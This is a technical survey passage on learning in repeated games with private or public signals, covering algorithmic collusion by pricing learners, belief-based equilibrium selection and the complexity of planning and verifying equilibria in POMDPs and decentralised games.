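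The prisoner's dilemma is a potential game, because defecting always raises a player's payoff by 1 and the number of defectors can serve as the potential. But the noisy version violates the other restriction, since each player's signal depends on the other's action. In a game that meets this restriction, threats cannot sustain cooperation, because players who cannot observe one another cannot punish a defection.

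### Learners with short memories and private signals

Threats are central to research on algorithmic collusion, where pricing programs learn to keep prices high by punishing price cuts. Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024), in *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, study learners in repeated games who remember only the last ℓ rounds. One of their methods is Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated payoffs Q(h, a) for each remembered history h and action a. After earning R and moving to history h′, the learner updates the entry by

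Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + γ [R + δ max over a′ of Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a)],

where γ is a small step size. The other methods are forms of gradient learning.

Suppose first that players see each other's actions and that a set of ℓ-round strategies is a strict equilibrium after every history. If Q-learners start with tables close enough to that equilibrium and take small enough steps, then with high probability the strategies their tables recommend never leave it. Gradient learners that start nearby converge to the same play. For patient players, a folk theorem holds for equilibria of this kind, so learners can settle on very collusive prices. These convergence results do not show how often that happens, because they require learners to start near the equilibrium, and Askenazi-Golan and colleagues leave open how many starting points are close enough.

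With private signals, the same result holds for a weaker kind of equilibrium, in which each player's strategy must be strictly better than every other strategy with the same short memory. A player with a longer memory may still gain by deviating.

Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 4 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Signals are always correct unless both players cooperate, in which case either player may see a false sign of defection. Both players use 1-MP, which requires each player to remember only their own last action and signal.

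Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and that, when both cooperate, each player has a 0.01 chance of being the only one to see a false defection. Against 1-MP, 1-MP itself earns 39.43, more than any other strategy with a one-round memory. But a player who sees a defection in the first round knows that the signal is false and that the other player will cooperate again. Ignoring the signal is worth 39.43 from then on, and punishing is worth 38.73. This happens only once in a hundred games, so ignoring the signal gains only about 0.006 over the whole game, but because of this gain a pair of 1-MP strategies is not an exact Nash equilibrium.

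A player with a one-round memory cannot use this. It sees the same record whether the bad signal comes in round one or round fifty, so it must treat both alike. By round fifty the other player may have begun to punish, so the signal is about as likely to be true as false. Cooperating again then lowers the player's payoff by 3.75 if the signal is true and raises it by only 0.69 if the signal is false.

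Short memory also affects which equilibria learners can reach. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues note that a sequential equilibrium usually requires beliefs that depend on the whole history, so their results do not show that learners can reach most such equilibria. Their proofs do extend to players with finitely many memory states, which can hold information from the distant past. But the theorems cover only strict equilibria, so they exclude belief-free strategies.

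### Learning from public signals

Short memory does not leave this gap when all the signals are public. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, Wang and Wu (2026) study players who act on the last L public signals. These signals form a state that everyone can see, so the repeated game becomes a game with finitely many visible states. If the other players use such strategies, a player has a best reply that also uses only the last L signals, as with the short-memory opponents that Zhu and Lin studied. An equilibrium in these strategies therefore remains an equilibrium when players can use longer memories.

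Wang and Wu also address which equilibrium the players reach. In their learning process, each player holds a belief about the others' strategies and plays a slightly randomised best reply to it. After many rounds, the player tests the belief against what it has seen. If the belief fails the test, the player draws a new one at random. If it passes, the player still occasionally replaces it, with probability

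ξ^f(V),

where V is the player's expected payoff, f is an increasing function with positive values, and ξ is a small number. With ξ = 0.01, a player whose f(V) is 1 abandons a sound belief once in 100 tests, and one whose f(V) is 2 does so once in 10,000. The player who is doing worst is the most likely to disturb the arrangement. As ξ shrinks to zero, the players spend nearly all their time in approximate equilibria that make the lowest f(V) as high as possible.

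In the Cournot model of competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. Wang and Wu's firms all see the same noisy signals of each other's output. Firms can collude by producing less than the competitive amount until a signal indicates that someone has deviated, then producing the competitive amount for a fixed number of periods. If colluding adds 1 to each firm's profit per period and cheating once adds 2.5, three periods of punishment are enough for very patient firms with accurate signals. Because such an equilibrium exists, the selection rule leads the firms to one in which the lowest-earning firm does about as well or better.

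Wang and Wu prove that the learning parameters can be set so that every long-run outcome gives each firm more than the lowest profit in the competitive equilibrium, if firms are patient enough, remember enough signals and see output accurately enough. If the firms are identical, their profits can come as close as desired to the highest possible when all firms produce the same amount. Allowing a longer memory never lowers the payoff that the selection rule maximises.

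Wang and Wu's conclusion that collusion is inevitable under these conditions applies to their learning rule, not to pricing algorithms in general. The firms must know the demand and cost functions, hold their strategies fixed over the same periods, and restart the game repeatedly to gather data. The theorem describes the limit in which exploration almost disappears, and does not cover how long the firms take to get there. The number of states also grows quickly. Two firms with ten output levels each can produce at least 100 different signals, so a memory of three periods gives at least a million states.

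## How hard each task is in the worst case

In most of these methods, the number of states multiplies with each extra period of memory or extra player. Complexity theory compares tasks by how much time or memory they need on their hardest inputs as the description of the game gets longer. The results below use six classes of problem:

- P: a program can solve the problem in polynomial time, which grows like a fixed power of the input's length.
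- NP: if the answer is yes, there is a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE: a program can solve the problem with a polynomial amount of memory, though it may need exponential time.
- EXPTIME: a program can solve the problem in exponential time.
- NEXP: if the answer is yes, there is a proof, possibly exponentially long, that a program can check in exponential time.
- NEXP^NP: as for NEXP, but the checking program can also get instant answers to problems in NP.

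Each class contains the ones above it. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as everything else in it. EXPTIME-complete and NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems don't have one either. No program can answer an undecidable problem correctly for every input.

| Task | Model | Result |
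|---|---|---|
| Find the best strategy | One player who sees the state | P-complete |
| Find the best strategy, finite horizon | POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Decide whether any strategy earns more than K, infinite horizon | POMDP | Undecidable, with or without discounting |
| Approximate the best payoff, infinite horizon | POMDP | Computable with discounting, undecidable without |
| Find the best joint plan, finite horizon | Decentralised POMDP, two or more agents | NEXP-complete |
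| Decide whether one team can guarantee its members positive payoffs, finite horizon | POSG with two teams of two or more | NEXP^NP-complete |
| Check a Nash equilibrium in automata, finite horizon | POSG, fixed number of players | PSPACE-complete |
| Check a Nash equilibrium in automata, infinite horizon | POSG | Undecidable |
| Check a subgame-perfect equilibrium, finite horizon | Game whose state everyone sees | In PSPACE |
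| Check a Nash equilibrium, finite horizon | Game whose state everyone sees | EXPTIME-complete |

### Planning for one player

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013, dating from 2000) starts from results that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved in 1987. Planning is P-complete for a player who sees the state and PSPACE-complete for a POMDP whose horizon is shorter than its number of states. The best action in a POMDP can depend on the whole history, and the number of histories grows exponentially with the horizon. But a program can work through the tree of histories one branch at a time, so it needs memory only for the current branch.

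With an infinite horizon, no program can always decide whether some plan succeeds with more than a given probability, as Madani et al. prove in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*. Nor can a program always decide whether some policy reaches a given total payoff, discounted or not, or a given average payoff. Their proof starts from a machine that reads a string of letters and moves at random between its states. No program can decide, for every such machine, whether some string leaves it in an accepting state with probability above 1/2.

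With discounting, value iteration can approximate the best payoff as closely as desired. Even a rough approximation can be impossible to compute without discounting, because work by Condon and Lipton implies that no program can always determine whether the best chance of reaching a goal is above 2/3 or below 1/3, even when one of the two is guaranteed to hold.

According to *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013), the problem remains when the player is restricted to finite memory but that memory can be of any size. Fixing the number of memory states removes it. For discounted payoffs and controllers that may randomise, *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (2011) shows that finding the best controller of a given size is NP-hard but in PSPACE.

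### Planning for several players

A team whose members receive separate signals faces a much harder problem than a single player. Bernstein and colleagues prove this using the problem of deciding whether a square grid can be filled with tiles under rules about which tiles may be neighbours. In their game, each of two agents privately learns one random position in the grid and then names a tile. The team loses a point if the agents name different tiles for the same position, or tiles that break a rule for neighbouring positions.

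Neither agent knows the other's position, so the team can guarantee no loss only if both follow the same correct tiling. On a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, the agents need only 40 periods to learn their positions, but each agent's plan must assign a tile to each of the 1,048,576 squares. A single player who saw both positions could pick any two tiles that fit. The result holds for any team of two or more agents whose horizon is shorter than the number of states. Exact algorithms probably need doubly exponential time on the worst inputs.

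Team problems with certain kinds of structure are easier to solve. Garrido-Merchán lists an NP-complete case in which each agent fully sees its own part of the world, no agent's actions affect another's part, and only the payoff links the agents. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives polynomial-time algorithms for some teams that share a goal.

Goldsmith and Mundhenk show in *Competition adds complexity* that it is NEXP^NP-complete to decide whether one team has strategies that give each member a positive expected payoff whatever a rival team does. The problem is this hard because a program must find the team's strategies and then check them against every reply. In the hardness proof, one team must tile a square so that the other cannot continue the tiling from the square's last row. The result needs at least two players on each side, and they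 leave the one-against-one case open. It also concerns a guaranteed payoff, so it does not show how hard it is to find an equilibrium.

### Verification as a series of best-reply problems

When the strategies are automata, verifying an equilibrium means solving the best-reply problem once for each player, and each of these problems is a POMDP.

For a fixed number of players and a short finite horizon, checking a Nash equilibrium is therefore in PSPACE, like planning for one player. Checking is no easier than planning in general, because adding an option to leave at the start with payoff K turns any POMDP into a verification problem. Leaving is then an equilibrium strategy exactly when no strategy in the POMDP earns more than K.

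The same construction makes verification undecidable over an infinite horizon. Suppose player 1 can leave with 0 or feed letters to the random machine without seeing its state, and player 2 has no decisions to make. If player 1 stops after n letters, it wins 1 when the machine is in an accepting state and loses 1 otherwise. If the machine accepts with probability P, the expected discounted payoff is δⁿ(2P − 1), which is positive only if P is above 1/2. Leaving is therefore an equilibrium strategy exactly when no string gives P above 1/2, and no algorithm can decide this for every machine. This game lacks full-support signals, so the argument does not settle the question for repeated games that have them.

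Verifying an equilibrium also requires an exact answer, while a player looking for a good strategy can accept a close one. If a profitable deviation exists, a program that keeps improving its approximation of the best reply will eventually detect the gain. At an equilibrium the gain is exactly zero, and no finite accuracy can distinguish zero from a very small gain. A program can always certify an approximate equilibrium, though. In the noisy prisoner's dilemma, value iteration starting from zero needs at most 73 backups to bring the error below 0.01 with a discount factor of 0.9, and at most 986 with a discount factor of 0.99.

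A verifier can sometimes stop with an exact answer, for example when a backup in policy iteration changes nothing. Belief-free equilibria are even easier to check because the verifier can treat the opponents' states as visible, so each best-reply problem is in P.

### A three-step test and its running time

Qiu analyses a test that does not solve the POMDP in full. For each player, it has three steps:

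1. For each of the player's automaton states, find the region of beliefs at which no one-shot extension does better.
2. Check that these regions are closed, meaning that Bayes' rule never moves a belief outside them.
3. Check that the player's initial beliefs lie in the regions.

The running time is exponential in the number of the opponents' automaton states, because of the first step. With k players and m states per automaton, the opponents have mᵏ⁻¹ joint states, so each region is a shape in mᵏ⁻¹ − 1 dimensions. Qiu finds its corners by solving a system of linear equations for every point that might be one. With three-state automata, two actions and two signals, the numbers are:

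| Players | Opponents' joint states | Dimensions of the belief | Constraints on each region | Systems to solve for each region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 20 | 231 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 26 | 18 million |
| 4 | 27 | 26 | 44 | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ |

Most of these systems do not produce a corner, and better methods avoid many of them. But with four players, the bound on the number of corners is still large, at about 290 million per region. If the game also has a changing world with ten states, the four-player belief covers 270 combinations instead of 27.

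A strategy that passes the test is an equilibrium, but Qiu's algorithm also rejects some equilibria. One example is 1-MP with δ = 0.9, x = 0.7, y = 1, p = 0.95 and q = 0.01, which is a best reply to itself if both players start by cooperating. The regions are beliefs of at least 0.938 in state R and at most 0.877 in state P. A player in P with a belief of 0.875 who defects and sees b moves to R with a belief of 0.935, just below the region for R, so the second step fails. But a player who starts in R and follows the strategy never has a belief above 0.25 while in P, so the failure never affects play. The verifier should check only the beliefs that can arise, as the method of Phelan and Skrzypacz does.

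Qiu also argues that verification is in NP, with the closed regions as the proof to be checked. Checking them takes polynomial time in the number of corners, but that number may itself be exponential, so the argument works only when the regions have a short description. Qiu leaves open whether the problem is NP-complete.

### Why a stricter equilibrium can be easier to check

*Verifying Equilibria in Finite-Horizon Probabilistic Concurrent Game Systems* (Rajasekaran and Vardi, 2026) studies finite-horizon games in which each player wants to reach certain states. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a set of strategies that is a Nash equilibrium after every history, including those the strategies rule out. Although this condition is stricter than Nash equilibrium, checking it is in PSPACE, whereas checking a Nash equilibrium is EXPTIME-complete.

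The difference comes from the one-shot deviation principle. If a strategy is not optimal after some history, there is a history where changing a single action helps. Suppose a player can take 0.9 now or enter a ten-step puzzle, which pays 1 if all ten choices are correct and 0 otherwise. Its strategy is to take the 0.9, and to choose wrongly at every step if it ever enters the puzzle. After nine correct choices, changing one action raises its payoff from 0 to 1, so the strategy is not subgame-perfect. A verifier needs only that history and action to show this.

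To show that the strategy is not part of a Nash equilibrium, the verifier must find a change that raises the player's payoff, measured from the start of the game. Entering the puzzle and changing nothing else gives a payoff of 0, so the player has to change eleven actions together. If the puzzle's payoff were only 0.8, the strategy would still contain the one-action mistake but would pass the Nash test. The verifier must therefore work out the value of the whole plan.

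Even a game with a short description can have a huge number of situations to check. Ten players with three-state automata, ten game states and 1,000 periods give about 590 million combinations. For subgame perfection, a program can compare the two payoffs digit by digit without storing the full list of combinations. For Nash equilibrium, Rajasekaran and Vardi prove that exponential time is unavoidable in the worst case. They build a game in which the players' automata simulate a computer, each storing one cell of its memory. An extra player can accept a payoff just below 1 or start the computation and try to steer it to success. Checking whether accepting is an equilibrium requires determining whether that player can make the computation succeed every time.

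In these games, every player sees the same sequence of states, and the automata respond only to those states. Each player can therefore work out the state of everyone's automaton, which players cannot do under private monitoring. Rajasekaran and Vardi leave for future work a related case in which automata move at random and players cannot see one another's automaton states.

Visible states do not make verification harder, even though EXPTIME is a larger class than PSPACE. Rajasekaran and Vardi let the number of players grow with the input and write the horizon in binary, so a horizon of a million periods takes only 20 digits. When the number of players is fixed and the horizon is no longer than the game's description, as in the POMDP results, checking either equilibrium with visible states takes polynomial time.

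### Finding the strategies

Finding strategies is often harder than verifying them. In a team, a program can quickly evaluate a proposed pair of small automata, but finding the best joint plan is NEXP-complete. Garrido-Merchán notes that in two-player zero-sum games of finite length, solving the linear program for an equilibrium takes time polynomial in the size of the game tree.

General payoffs are harder even in a one-shot game with no hidden information. Finding a Nash equilibrium for two players is PPAD-complete. Search problems in the class PPAD always have a solution, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for solving all of them. Correlated equilibria of the same game are easy to find because they satisfy a short list of linear inequalities. But when the game has a changing state, finding even an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard if the players' joint rule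 can depend only on the current state, though the proof for the standard definition relies on an unproved conjecture.

In potential games, repeated best replies always reach an equilibrium, but they can take exponentially many steps even when each reply is easy to compute.

The number of automata to search also grows quickly with the number of states. The noisy prisoner's dilemma has 5,832 automata with three states, 1,048,576 with four and 312.5 million with five, and each distinct one needs its own best-reply calculation.
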